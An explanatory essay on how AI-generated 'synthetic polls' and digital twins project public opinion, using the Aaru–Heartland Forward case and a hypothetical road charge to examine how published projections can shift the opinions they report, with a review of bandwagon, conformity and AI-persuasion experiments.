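# How AI projections of public opinion can change the opinions they report

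## What does it mean for an AI to project public opinion, and how can the projection change it?

An AI projection of public opinion is an AI output that someone presents as what a public thinks, or would think, about a question nobody has asked that public. Most current projections come from language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce new text. A model can answer a questionnaire as thousands of imagined people for a small fraction of the cost of interviewing real ones, and pollsters and market researchers have begun to sell the results. People read these results and act on them, and what they learn about each other's opinions may change their own. If their opinions move toward the projection, it can come to look correct partly because someone published it.

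A projection of this kind reached the news in March 2026. Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026), a story about a campaign to reduce deaths among new mothers in the United States, cited findings by a firm named Aaru that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. Aaru had run a computer simulation for Heartland Forward, the Arkansas nonprofit behind the campaign. No people took part, as Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht pointed out in a New York Times essay, which The Straits Times reprinted as *It’s called ‘silicon sampling’ and it’s going to ruin public opinion polling*. Axios later described Aaru as "an AI simulation research firm" and recorded the change in an editor's note, but kept the phrase "a majority of people" in the corrected sentence.

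The sentence draws on Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), which reports that 52.6% trust physicians and 52.1% trust nurses. The published summary has no figure for people's *own* doctors. Heartland Forward's press release (2026) put the simulated support for its policies under the heading "A Clear National Mandate" and disclosed the "simulation-based polling methodology" only in a note near the end. Twelve days after the first story, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026) repeated another number from the simulation, that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious issue, and attributed it to the nonprofit without mentioning a simulation.

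The case shows that a projection can reach the public looking like an ordinary poll, and the effects discussed below depend on this. Most Americans may well trust doctors, though, and a survey of real people might have found a larger majority. There is also no sign that these stories changed any reader's mind.

### Three claims behind one number

Suppose a city is considering charging drivers to enter its centre, and someone announces that most residents support the charge. This could mean that most residents support it now, that most would say they support it if a pollster rang them tonight, or that most would come to support it after a few weekends of studying the traffic figures and debating the charge with their neighbours.

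Pollsters can often treat what people think and what they would answer as the same thing, but the two differ on questions that nobody has asked. A resident who has never thought about road charging may have no view on it. She will probably answer a pollster anyway, and might answer differently if the question were worded differently. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026), a political science preprint, describes the whole study of public opinion as caught uneasily between beliefs that people hold and responses collected with imperfect instruments. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts. A measurement requires something that already exists, whereas a forecast concerns an outcome that has yet to happen. He considers the share of voters who would choose a candidate today much less real than a count of ballots.

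An AI projection made without interviews is a forecast under this distinction. Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's newsletter on polls and elections, says that the simulation collects no new data and that its output is a prediction of what a poll would find. Anyone with the money can check that prediction by running the poll.

It is much harder to check what people would want after learning and discussing more. The closest test is a minipublic, a randomly selected group of citizens who study and discuss an issue and then report their view. A minipublic takes weeks or months and produces one group's verdict, and a second group might have reached a different one. DeliberationBench, a benchmark that compares changes of mind due to AI with those that follow organised deliberation, relies on the assumption that another random sample would not have moved in a dramatically different way, as Cosmos Institute's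 *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* acknowledges. There is also no agreed point at which people have learned enough. If a minipublic rejects the road charge after an AI projected that informed residents would accept it, a defender of the projection can always reply that the group needed another month.

These claims are easy to confuse. Heartland Forward had a forecast of survey answers, but it announced that Americans were united, which is a claim about what they think now. It then called the result a mandate, which suggests a judgement that citizens would stand by.

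### How the projections are made

A synthetic poll, also known as silicon sampling, projects public opinion by having a language model answer survey questions as many simulated people. In the simplest version Silver Bulletin describes, the operator gives the model a demographic profile, such as a white, college-educated woman in Utah who earns $70,000 a year, and asks it the survey question. The operator repeats this a few thousand times with other profiles and adds up the answers. Companies add to this method. Aaru gives its simulated people the news they would likely consume. Electric Twin, a competitor, uses its customers' own data about an audience, makes several predictions for each simulated respondent with different models and prompts, and averages them.

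Heartland Forward's summary describes Aaru's approach as free of bias, respondent fatigue and interviewer effects. Simulated respondents do not get tired, but Silver Bulletin dismisses the suggestion that they are free of bias as preposterous, since the models bring biases of their own. The method may also be weakest on novel questions, where a projection is most tempting. One interviewee told the New Statesman (2026) that it could serve for a routine market research tracker but might fail on anything new.

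A digital twin is an AI model's simulation of one real person, built from data on that person and made to answer or vote as they would. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a large trial in which Pew repeated three of its surveys from January to April 2026 on AI counterparts of the people who had answered them. The comparisons covered 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 panel members, all of whom had also completed an earlier Pew survey on their political outlook. Pew chose twins partly because it could weight them and sort them by party, age or race exactly as it does with people, and partly because it could see which groups and kinds of question the model got wrong. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the match was poor overall.

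Twins can also answer questions that their human originals never saw. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers chose between random pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero and his co-authors trained six language models on some of these choices and on the volunteers' age, sex, location and political orientation, then had the models predict choices left out of the training data. The models tended to predict better than a simple rule that left-wing volunteers always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing volunteers always prefer Bolsonaro's. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample of volunteers also gave a closer estimate of the full group's preferences than the sample alone.

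The result is encouraging for the thesis's goal of having twins act as political assistants. But it concerns what people would answer, and the volunteers did not study or debate the policies between making the choices the models learned from and the choices the models predicted.

To project what people would want after deliberation, a model has to imitate the deliberation too. Jan Leike (2023), in *A proposal for importing society's values*, set out a way to build such a system. Leike was then leading alignment research at OpenAI, and he posted the idea in March 2023 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, as a personal suggestion and not a company plan. His concern was that AI systems increasingly have to take positions on contested questions, and that technology companies mostly choose those positions by themselves. The procedure has four steps:

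1. The developers collect questions that turn on values, such as how a chatbot should respond to a politically sensitive request.
2. They hire people of varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions, with AI assistants to help them with the facts, and record the discussions and outcomes. Each participant might also write a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shaped their views.
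3. They train a language model on the recordings, so that it learns to imitate each participant when given that participant's background.
4. For a new question, they run many copies of the model with different backgrounds, let the copies debate, and turn the debate into one answer by a vote or a negotiated compromise.

Leike argued for simulating minipublics because a reasonably representative real one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, while an AI system may face millions of questions about values and need provisional answers within minutes. He did not want simulations to replace real minipublics, and he thought humans should always take part in important decisions. He imagined a button beside each ChatGPT response that a user could press to contest the response. This would start a simulated minipublic on whether the response was appropriate, and the user could read the debate or join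 in.

He also acknowledged that it would be hard to know whether the simulation worked. Developers could ask the original participants how well the model represented them. The measure closest to what he cared about, agreement with a real minipublic on the same question, was also the most expensive. He wanted continuing checks against real people, which are possible only where the simulated backgrounds belong to people who could actually deliberate. A basic drawback he listed was that the models of 2023 were bad at simulating how people change their minds during a long discussion. A longer-term problem was that he wanted simulated people to think better without changing their values, but people's values tend to change as they get more education and learn to think more critically.

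Leike presented the proposal as a practical step towards coherent extrapolated volition, an idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* defines this as what existing humans would want a very advanced AI to do if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly. It covers only matters on which most people would want the same thing under those conditions.

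Leike's version is more modest because it uses only the values people hold when the deliberations are recorded. Astral Codex Ten, in *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, objects that such a scheme could bind the whole future to the opinions of a dozen ordinary people from 2025. Leike's remedy was to record new deliberations after people's views had changed. But by the second round, the participants may have spent years using an AI whose answers came from the first.

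### The loop, and the opinion it hides

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 46% of residents would support the road charge without seeing any projection of public opinion, and that a synthetic poll overestimates that share.

1. A firm has a language model answer as several thousand residents and projects 58% support.
2. The local newspaper publishes the figure.
3. Residents who had assumed that most of their neighbours were against the charge now believe that most are for it. Their perceived public opinion, meaning what they believe other people think, has moved.
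4. Some of them warm to the charge as a result, and support rises to 52%.
5. A new survey records the 52%, and the letters, posts and news stories of those weeks carry the friendlier mood.
6. The firm feeds this material into its next projection.

When the firm checks its projection against the new survey, it finds an error of six points. The original error was twelve. The projection has become more accurate because the residents' opinions have moved towards it, not because the model has improved. If the residents had reacted against the projection, the firm would have found an error of more than twelve points.

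We could detect this if we knew the 46% figure, which is the residents' unexposed opinion, or what they would think if they had not been shown the projection or felt its effects. An ordinary survey can estimate this figure before publication, but afterwards it becomes a counterfactual, which a survey of people who have read the newspaper no longer measures directly.

Any step in the loop can fail. Residents may never see the figure, or they may see it and not care what their neighbours think. The idea behind step 3 is old. Weatherby and Recht recall the journalist Walter Lippmann, who wrote in 1922 that people carry "pictures in their heads" of the society they live in, and few residents can check such a picture against the whole city. Step 6 depends on how the firm works, because a model that never receives new material cannot absorb the change. Aaru gives its simulated people current news,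 so a story about one projection could become part of the input for the next. There is no evidence that this has happened.

A projection can also change opinion by influencing decisions, even if only the decision-makers see it. If the city council takes the 58% as permission and introduces the charge, residents will judge it by how it affects their journeys and how much they pay. The political scientist James Bisbee says in Mother Jones' *Polling has an AI respondent problem* (2026) that politicians rely deeply on public polls to understand the public mood and adjust their policies.

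Heartland Forward's simulation put support at 75.7% for longer coverage after birth under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In its second story, Axios reported that an Arkansas legislator was interested in bringing back a bill to extend that coverage to a year. The story doesn't connect his plan to the simulation, but anyone arguing for the bill could have cited the figure.

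This is why the definition of unexposed opinion covers being affected by a projection as well as seeing it. Arbital raises the same problem on a much larger scale, arguing that one cannot simply ask an advanced AI to predict what civilisation will think in a thousand years, because the AI will itself affect the answer. The city council could keep the 58% figure confidential, which would prevent the newspaper from changing anyone's opinion. But once the charge is in force, even residents who never heard of the projection live with its consequences.

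## Do people change their views when told what the public thinks?

In the road-charge example, readers first revised their beliefs about what their neighbours thought, and some then changed their own views. Ordinary polls seem to bring about the first change fairly easily. In two experiments, Stoetzer, Leemann and Traunmueller (*Learning from Polls During Electoral Campaigns*, 2022) found that people regard polls as rather imprecise but still give them more weight than their own earlier beliefs about party strength.

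It is harder to show that people then change their own views. Researchers call a shift towards the position reported as popular a bandwagon effect, and a shift away from it an underdog effect. People tend to assume that others agree with them, so the fact that supporters of a policy often think it popular is little evidence that its popularity persuaded them. To get around this problem, researchers choose at random who sees a poll, or which figure they see. The poll experiments below presented results as the opinions of real people, never as an AI's projection.

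### Why a figure might change someone's mind

A resident who has never studied road charging may reason that if most of her neighbours support it, some of them probably know something she doesn't. In *How aggregated opinions shape beliefs*, a review of research from several disciplines, Oktar and Lombrozo call this learning. The figure for public support is indirect evidence, not an argument for the charge, and its value depends on how many people answered, how good their judgement is, and whether they reached their views independently.

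People can be quite good at using others' opinions to judge whether something is true. In the experiments behind *Learning From Aggregated Opinion* (2024), participants saw how many members of a group had judged a statement true, then estimated how likely it was to be true. On the whole, their estimates were closest to those of a Bayesian model, which combines prior beliefs with new evidence according to the rules of probability. People are worse at noticing when opinions have been copied. Oktar and Lombrozo describe studies in which participants failed to distinguish repeated from independent information at all. A reader who sees the same poll in three newspapers may therefore count it more than once.

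People also have less to learn from public opinion on some questions than on others. A resident's neighbours may well know whether a charge would reduce traffic. But its fairness to people who have to drive to work is partly a question of values, and a resident who sees it that way has less reason to defer to the neighbours.

People may also change their views to fit in. In the classic conformity experiments, a participant sat with six to nine actors who all gave the same wrong answer to an easy question about the length of a line. Most participants repeated the wrong answer aloud at least once, and a smaller number later said privately that they had changed their beliefs. Conformity is weaker when people answer in private, and someone reading a poll at home has no group watching, though she may still expect to discuss the subject with friends. Besco (2016), a conference paper, found that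 party supporters who often talk about their vote with others are especially sensitive to polls. This fits the explanation, but such people may also pay more attention to polls.

Siding with the expected winner is a slightly different motive. Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues (2017), in *How Election Polls Shape Voting Behaviour*, suggest that belonging to a strong group may bring satisfaction and confidence. They also describe how people adapt in advance to an outcome they expect, which makes it easier to accept. A resident who reads that 58% support the road charge might conclude that it is coming and start to notice its good points. In elections, voters may also have a strategic reason, because they don't want to waste a vote on a party with no chance. An opinion about a road charge isn't wasted in this way, so election experiments may pick up a motive that matters little for polls on policy.

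Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, tried to separate these motives. They questioned 1,007 Polish voters a month before the 2019 parliamentary election and asked afterwards how they had voted. Voters who scored low on a quiz about Polish politics were more likely to move towards the leading parties, and the researchers found little sign that voters moved because they wanted to be on the winning side. Two further experiments, which simulated elections for participants in the United States and the European Union, confirmed that low expertise strengthens the bandwagon effect. Lammers and colleagues conclude that people follow a rule of thumb that the majority is usually right.

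The same studies linked movement towards the trailing parties to concerns about fairness. Distrust can produce a similar shift. Oktar and Lombrozo point out that someone who believes a group is nearly always wrong should treat its agreement as evidence for the opposite view. But strong reactions against other people's opinions seem to be uncommon. *Polarization on Social Media* reports that seeing others' opinions mostly drew people towards those opinions. It found only weak evidence of movement away, and only where the disagreement was very large.

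Opposite reactions to a poll can cancel out in the totals. If 5% of voters switch to the leading party because of a poll and another 5% switch away from it, the totals stay the same although a tenth of the electorate has reacted. Lammers and colleagues think this may explain why studies of aggregate results disagree. They cite research on Brazil's 2018 presidential election, in which technical faults meant that some people voted after the first results were announced. That research suggested a sizeable bandwagon effect and no underdog effect. Research on India, where states banned publishing polls at different times, found instead that trailing parties had more support where polls were available.

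### Changing an opinion and keeping quiet about it

A poll can also affect what people are willing to say without affecting what they think. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in 1974 that this could produce a spiral of silence. Her hypothesis, as Arnesen, Johannesson and colleagues (2017) summarise it in *Do Polls Influence Opinions?*, is that people who believe they are in the minority stop expressing their views because they fear isolation. The majority then sounds larger than it is, so more of the minority fall silent.

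Some researchers think most conformity changes what people say without changing what they believe. *Political Chameleons* (Carlson and Settle, 2016) defines conformity as self-censorship to match a socially desirable norm, and excludes attitude change. *Can Social Pressure Stifle Free Speech?* (Morales and Samahita, 2023) distinguishes between stating a different view in public and staying silent.

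To observe either response, researchers need to know what people thought beforehand. *How do personal opinions relate to online expressions* (2024) first asked second-generation Moroccan and Turkish Dutch participants for their personal opinions on sexual liberalism, then randomly assigned them to a progressive, conservative or mixed online discussion. Conservatives were less likely to express their own opinions in a progressive discussion than in a conservative one, and more likely to say something that differed from their private answers. Progressives showed no such difference between discussions.

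Keeping quiet may eventually affect behaviour too. Neuroscience News' *People in the Minority Often Self-Silence, Affecting Their Behavior* describes research at Ohio State University in which people who held back a minority view later acted in line with the majority, even when they could have acted on their own view anonymously.

For the road charge, the difference between changing one's mind and going quiet matters most when the firm collects new material. A resident who has come to support the charge will probably say so in an anonymous survey. A resident who still opposes it but has stopped writing to the newspaper or arguing online will say so in the survey too. If the firm relies on letters and posts for its next projection, it will find less opposition in both cases, although only the first resident has changed her mind.

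### How far opinion moves for each point published

David Rothschild of Microsoft Research and Neil Malhotra of Stanford University published an experiment in 2014 that directly varied the reported level of support. Between November 2011 and January 2012, they questioned 234 Americans through an online panel about three policies: reducing the number of troops in Afghanistan, signing more free trade agreements, and using public money to finance elections. Participants first gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that they would vote for each policy in a referendum. They then answered fifteen questions on other subjects, so that they would be less likely to repeat their earlier answers automatically.

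Next, each participant read a figure for the percentage of Americans who supported each policy and gave a new probability. Participants were told the figures were calculated from the best available polls, but the researchers had drawn them at random from 20% to 80%, in steps of five percentage points. The researchers told participants the true figures at the end.

Participants who saw higher figures tended to become more supportive. Over the whole range, from 20% to 80%, average support rose by 8.11 points, and the result was very unlikely to be due to chance. Dividing this by the 60-point difference in published support gives the response slope, the number of points by which actual support moves for each point of change in published support:

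8.11 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.135

Increasing the published figure by ten points would raise support by a little over one point. The table shows this calculation for each policy, with approximate 95% ranges based on the published standard errors.

| Policy | Rise in support as the published figure goes from 20% to 80% | Approximate 95% range | Response slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| More free trade agreements | 13.5 points | 5 to 22 | 0.225 |
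| Fewer troops in Afghanistan | 6.3 points | −2 to 14 | 0.10 |
| Public financing of elections | 3.5 points | −5 to 12 | 0.06 |
| All three together | 8.1 points | 4 to 13 | 0.135 |

Only the result for free trade is statistically significant on its own. Rothschild and Malhotra offered three possible reasons why this effect was the largest. First, free trade divided the parties much less. Strong Democrats and strong Republicans differed by about 4 points on it, compared with 26 on Afghanistan and 20 on public financing. Second, more participants were undecided about it, with 20% giving a probability of 49, 50 or 51, against 14% and 15% for the other policies. Third, people had little idea what others thought about it. In a follow-up study, the median guess was that 71% of the public supported withdrawing troops, 35% supported public financing, and exactly 50% supported free trade.

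These explanations are plausible, but the ranges in the table overlap widely, and the difference between the policies could be partly chance. There is better evidence that strength of opinion matters, because this comparison combines all three policies. The researchers measured strength by how far each participant's first answer was from 50. They estimated that someone who began at 50 would move by almost 19 points across the full range of published figures, a slope of about 0.31. Someone who began at 25 or 75 would move by about 9 points, and someone who began at 0 or 100 would hardly move. The scale may explain part of this, since a person who answers 100 cannot become more supportive, but she could still have become less supportive after seeing a low figure.

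The follow-up study also shows why the random figures were necessary. Without them, people who guessed that public support was one point higher were 0.74 to 1.00 points more supportive, depending on the policy. If this reflected only the influence of perceived public opinion, the response slope would be five to seven times as large as in the experiment. Most of the association probably comes from people projecting their own views onto others.

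The slope of 0.135 is a rough estimate. With only 234 participants, the margin of error runs from about 0.06 to 0.21. The researchers measured the effect immediately after a single exposure, so they could not tell whether it would last or whether seeing the same figure repeatedly would make it larger. All participants saw a figure, so the slope compares seeing a high figure with seeing a low one, not seeing a figure with seeing none. It also measures the average probability that participants gave of voting for a policy, which translates into a share of supporters only if people can predict their own votes reasonably well.

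In the invented road-charge example, people reacted much more strongly, and a twelve-point overestimate raised support by six points. If publishing the correct figure would have changed nothing, the slope there is 0.5. With a slope of 0.135, the same overestimate would raise support by only about 1.6 points.

### Does an early error grow?

Polls influence people one after another, and the next poll may reflect how early readers reacted. Arnesen and colleagues designed an experiment around this possibility. In March 2015, they asked members of the Norwegian Citizen Panel, an online panel recruited by random sampling, about compulsory measles vaccination for children. In October and November of that year, they asked about accepting more Syrian refugees than parliament had already agreed to. Both subjects were in the news at the time. In all, 4,582 people took part in at least one of the experiments.

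The procedure, which a script ran automatically, worked as follows:

1. The first 10 to 15 people to answer produced an initial poll. The researchers kept it this small so that it was more likely to be wrong.
2. The script divided the next 425 people at random between a treatment group, who saw the poll as a pie chart, and a control group, who did not. Everyone then gave their opinion on a seven-point scale.
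3. The answers of the treatment group became the poll shown to the next treatment group, and so on until the survey closed. Each treatment group had its own control group, so that events in the news would affect both.

The researchers did not find that an inaccurate first poll pushed the next group's answers in the same direction, and those answers the group after, as would be expected if readers followed polls strongly enough. The initial poll on refugees showed 40% in favour. In the group that saw it, 52% agreed, and in the group that saw the 52% figure, 61% agreed, but differences between treatment and control groups were not statistically significant at any stage. On vaccination, people who saw the polls agreed slightly more strongly throughout, but not significantly. Arnesen concluded in his summary for the London School of Economics that there is little reason to fear that polls by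 themselves become self-fulfilling prophecies.

The experiment is evidence against a dramatic cascade on these two questions, but much weaker evidence against an effect as small as the American one. According to Arnesen, about six in ten respondents supported accepting more refugees, so the initial figure of 40% was roughly 20 points too low. With a slope of 0.135, an error of that size would reduce support by 2.7 points. If the script divided the 425 people evenly, each group had about 210 members, and the percentages agreeing in two groups of that size can easily differ by nine points by chance. An effect of 2.7 points would have been too small to detect, and it would also have shrunk from one group to the next.

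An early error had even less chance to spread in the vaccination experiment. The initial poll showed 93% in favour and the eventual figure was about nine in ten, so there was hardly any error to pass on, and people were in effect told something true that many of them had not realised. Arnesen and colleagues also acknowledge that support was already so high that it had little room to rise.

Participants who saw the vaccination polls raised their estimates of public support, and a statistical analysis suggested that this in turn moved their own opinions in the same direction. The feedback loop requires both steps, but the evidence for the second is weaker. The researchers randomly assigned the polls but not the beliefs about others, and their analysis assumes that nothing else affected both those beliefs and the participants' own opinions. Participants' estimates of public opinion on refugees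 did not change significantly, perhaps because they were already fairly accurate.

On both questions, seeing a poll also reduced the number of participants who chose "neither agree nor disagree", by between 25% and 29%. Arnesen and colleagues take this to mean that polls make people more opinionated and more inclined to take a stand. The pie charts may have contributed, since they divided the public into those who agreed and those who disagreed, which could have suggested that participants were expected to do one or the other. Either way, a poll can reduce the number of people who say they have no view without changing the average. For a question that nobody has asked before, this could matter more than a shift of one or two points. Residents who had never thought about road charging might take a side after reading that their city was divided over it, and a later survey would record firmer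 opinions than they had held before.

### Polls about parties

The largest experiment, reported in *Off the Fence, onto the Bandwagon?* (Van Der Meer, Hakhverdian and Aaldering, 2016), tested how actual poll results from previous weeks affected 23,421 people's voting intentions in Dutch elections. Reporting the results alone had no effect, but emphasising that a party was growing in the polls increased its support, although the researchers describe the effect as subtle.

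Dahlgaard and colleagues found a similar result in Denmark in January 2014, with 3,011 respondents. They wrote four newspaper articles about invented polls, which political journalists checked for realism. In these polls, the Social Democrats, who then had about 21% support in real polls, gained or lost five points, and the Conservatives, who had about 4%, gained or lost two. Each article included a graph and comments from a political scientist. Respondents read either one article, which stayed on the screen for at least 30 seconds, or none, and then said how they would vote.

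For both parties, people who read about a gain were significantly more likely to support the party than people who read about a loss. Compared with reading nothing, a gain significantly raised support when the researchers analysed the two parties together, while a loss made no detectable difference. The difference between these two effects was not itself statistically significant, so the study does not establish that good news has more effect than bad news. Respondents also read the numbers together with a headline, a graph and an expert's comments, so it is impossible to say how much the numbers contributed. The researchers accepted this because voters usually encounter polls in much the same form.

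Together, the two studies suggest that people are influenced more by reports that support is changing than by reports of its current level. A single projection that 58% of residents favour a road charge doesn't show any change. But a newspaper could compare it with an older poll and announce that support is surging, presenting a difference in method as a change in opinion.

Farjam (2021), in *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations*, used money to make the choice more serious than stating an intention in a survey. Participants voted on how to distribute $1,200 between politically active organisations. When they could see polls, votes for the most popular option rose by 7% on average, while votes for minority options and those with middling support fell. The effect was similar across political issues and voting systems.

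### Who moves, and by how much

Polls can sway people even on bitterly contested questions. In *Social conformity or attitude persistence?*, Farjam and Loxbo (2024) tested this on seven of the most contentious issues in American politics by having participants donate to organisations on opposing sides. Ideologically moderate people who saw polls moved from the minority position to the majority one, whatever the issue, while people with extreme views mostly kept theirs. Polls also discouraged people with minority views in general from participating, and only a small group of extremists resisted both effects.

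This is more conformity than other research on controversial questions would suggest. In *How Beliefs Persist Amid Controversy*, Oktar and Lombrozo (2025) asked 1,250 Americans about 96 issues in science, politics, morality and religion, and told them how many people disagreed with them. Disagreement was on average about 25% higher than participants had assumed, yet around 85% said they did not question their views, and around 75% did not change them at all. Oktar and Lombrozo suggest that people may keep a belief despite disagreement because they think those who disagree are ignorant or biased, regard the question as subjective or unknowable, expect to suffer for changing their minds, or do not think enough about the disagreement.

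The two results can be reconciled. If three-quarters of people don't change their views at all, the remaining quarter can still shift the average by several points. Donating money is also different from stating a belief, since someone may stop giving to a cause that looks hopeless but still believe in it.

Research on scientific consensus gives a rough check on the size of these effects. In the meta-analyses that Oktar and Lombrozo review, telling people how many scientists agree on something shifts beliefs by 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). They calculate that the lower figure would be about two points on a typical 100-point scale. Rothschild and Malhotra's 8-point effect was a quarter of a standard deviation, but it came from a 60-point difference in reported support. People have more reason to defer to scientists on a question of fact than to the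 public on a question of policy, so it would be surprising if ordinary polls regularly had much larger effects.

It is less clear whether undecided people are the easiest to influence. They were in Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment, and Farjam and Loxbo's results for moderates suggest the same. Van Der Meer and colleagues, with a hundred times as many participants as Rothschild and Malhotra, found no evidence that the effect was stronger among undecided voters. The Danish experiment found no significant differences by age, sex, education or previous vote, though the researchers called this analysis exploratory. Undecided voters usually know the parties and have heard what other people think of them, so they may need a poll less than someone facing an unfamiliar question about trade.

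AI projections are most likely to be used on unfamiliar questions, where few people have firm views, the parties have not taken sides, and no earlier poll has shaped expectations. If Rothschild and Malhotra were right about free trade, a published figure should influence people more on these questions than on established controversies. Their estimated slope of 0.31 for people who began exactly in the middle may then be a better guide than the average of 0.135. None of these studies tested a question that was entirely new to the public, so this is an extrapolation from a small sample.

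If a projection overestimates support for the road charge by twelve points, the two slopes give a rise in support of between 1.6 and 3.7 points. A rise in that range would produce a majority if support without the projection were 49%, but not if it were 46%.

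## Does it matter that the source is an AI and the opinion is hypothetical?

The people in the poll experiments believed that the figures came from real members of the public. An AI projection differs in ways that could make it more or less influential. The firm behind it may have interviewed nobody, and a reader who learns this may decide that the figure is no evidence of what her neighbours think. The projection may be about what people would think after studying a subject. It may also come with reasons, since a language model can write a simulated resident's remarks about cleaner air as easily as a percentage.

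The most direct test would show some people a policy's support in a human poll, show others the same figure as the result of an AI simulation, and measure whether each group's own views change. No published experiment appears to have done this, but researchers have tested parts of the comparison separately.

### An AI's recommendation and news about the neighbours

Most research on conformity to AI concerns an AI's own answer to a question. For example, a resident who asks a chatbot whether the road charge is a good idea might follow its recommendation because she thinks it draws on a lot of traffic research. If she reads instead that an AI projects 58% support among residents, that research hardly matters. She has to judge whether the AI can predict her neighbours' opinions, and then whether their support is a good reason to support the charge herself.

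The social motives for following a poll, such as fear of being judged and wanting to side with the winner, also depend on the poll describing real people. In one of the experiments described below, a participant who had heard an AI's answers to moral dilemmas told an interviewer, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." An AI doesn't vote in referendums either, so its recommendation doesn't show which side will win. A projection of public opinion can bring back both motives if the reader believes it, because the residents it describes can judge her and vote.

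The response slope can be expressed as how far a reader's estimate of public support moves for each published point, multiplied by how far her own support moves for each point of that estimate. If readers adjusted their estimates half as much for a labelled projection as for a poll, and nothing else changed, the slope of 0.135 from Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment would fall to about 0.07. Experiments on AI advice don't measure either of these two responses, but they can show whether people dismiss a source simply because it is a machine.

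On questions with right answers, people generally don't discount advice because it comes from an algorithm. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) compared advice labelled as coming from an algorithm with advice labelled as coming from a crowd. As the task became harder, people relied more on the algorithm relative to the crowd, although they also disregarded bad advice more strongly when it was labelled as the algorithm's. In *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, people changed their first answer 31% of the time after algorithmic advice and 18% of the time after social advice.

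Predicting how a city would answer a survey is also a difficult task with a right answer, so a reader might trust an AI to do it. Whether to support the road charge is a different kind of question, and she could fully accept the projection without changing her mind about the charge.

### When several AIs agree

A synthetic poll reports agreement among many simulated people. The most similar experiments give participants several AI advisers that agree with each other.

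Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, recruited 127 people in Britain and the United States. Each discussed a factual question and a question of values, such as a policy preference, in a group chat with three AI agents running on GPT-4o. In one group, all three agents opposed the participant's opinion throughout. In a second group, only one agent did. In a third, one agent opposed it at first and the other two later switched to that agent's side. Participants marked their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 at the start and around each of four rounds of chat.

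On factual questions, unanimous opposition changed opinions fastest and furthest. The change was 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations larger than when the agents switched sides one at a time. On questions of values, opinions moved less consistently and, on average across all conditions, 6.7 points less than on factual questions.

Participants also wondered whether the agents were independent. When the messages sounded repetitive or scripted, people often suspected coordinated pressure and became more attached to their original view. Some dismissed the agents that agreed with them as "yes-men".

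The suspicion would be reasonable for a synthetic poll, because its thousands of respondents may all come from one language model and their agreement can reflect a habit of that model. But readers may not notice this, just as they may not notice when people copy each other's opinions. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AIs on predictions such as whether a defendant would reoffend. The advisers were simple statistical models, all drawn from the same larger model and all correct 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much, and a single dissenter weakened the pressure to conform.

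Tsuchiya and Baba contrast their subject with social issues, where earlier research suggested that people treat AI as a calculation or search tool and don't see agreement among several agents as a sign of reliability. Lee and Lee's weaker results on values are consistent with that research. A projection of 58% support is also a much weaker signal than a unanimous panel, because it implies that about two in five simulated residents disagree.

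### When the answer comes with reasons

The strongest claim about AI and moral opinion comes from *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), a study from the neuroscience laboratory of Sberbank, a Russian bank. The researchers gave 165 people eighteen moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered without influence. The other participants first heard scripted answers, which went against generally accepted moral norms on twelve of the dilemmas.

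1. In the human group, the participant joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer. The participant always spoke third from last.
2. In the AI group, a synthetic voice gave the answer. The researchers introduced it as an autonomous AI, but a person behind the scenes was playing recorded messages.
3. In the AI reasoning group, the same kind of voice added one or two sentences of philosophical justification.

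The researchers measured how far each participant's answers were from a reference set, and treated a smaller distance as more conformity. The average distance was 1.12 in the human group, 1.23 in the group shown AI with reasoning, and 1.56 in the group shown AI answers alone. The two AI groups differed by 0.80 standard deviations, a large gap. The human group and the AI with reasoning group differed by 0.22, which was not statistically significant, so Venerina and colleagues describe AI with reasoning as functionally equivalent to human influence.

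That conclusion is too strong for groups of about 41 people. By a rough calculation from the published standard error, the human majority's true advantage over AI with reasons could be as large as 0.40 points on this scale, close to the 0.42 reported for its advantage over AI without reasons. No group heard humans give reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an AI from the effect of a justification. The scoring is also confusing, because the paper derives the reference answers from the control group, which heard no scripted answers, yet counts closeness to those reference answers as conformity. Taken literally, this would reverse the result. The finding needs a clearer account or a replication before it can support much.

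Participants in the experiment gave each answer aloud and then recorded it on an individual form. In the human group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the AI reasoning group and 0.8% in the AI group. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the actors mostly changed what people said, while the AI's reasons changed what they thought. Someone reading a projection at home also forms her opinion in private, so the reasons printed beside the percentage may influence her more than the size of the majority.

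Other experiments differ on how much an AI's arguments change people's views. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), which had 4,088 American participants, about 44% of those who discussed a political issue with a language model said it had changed their views. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that chatting with an AI that took the opposite side moved people 0.122 points further on a rating scale than reading fixed statements, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI's own answers moved 1.2 points towards the human's position.

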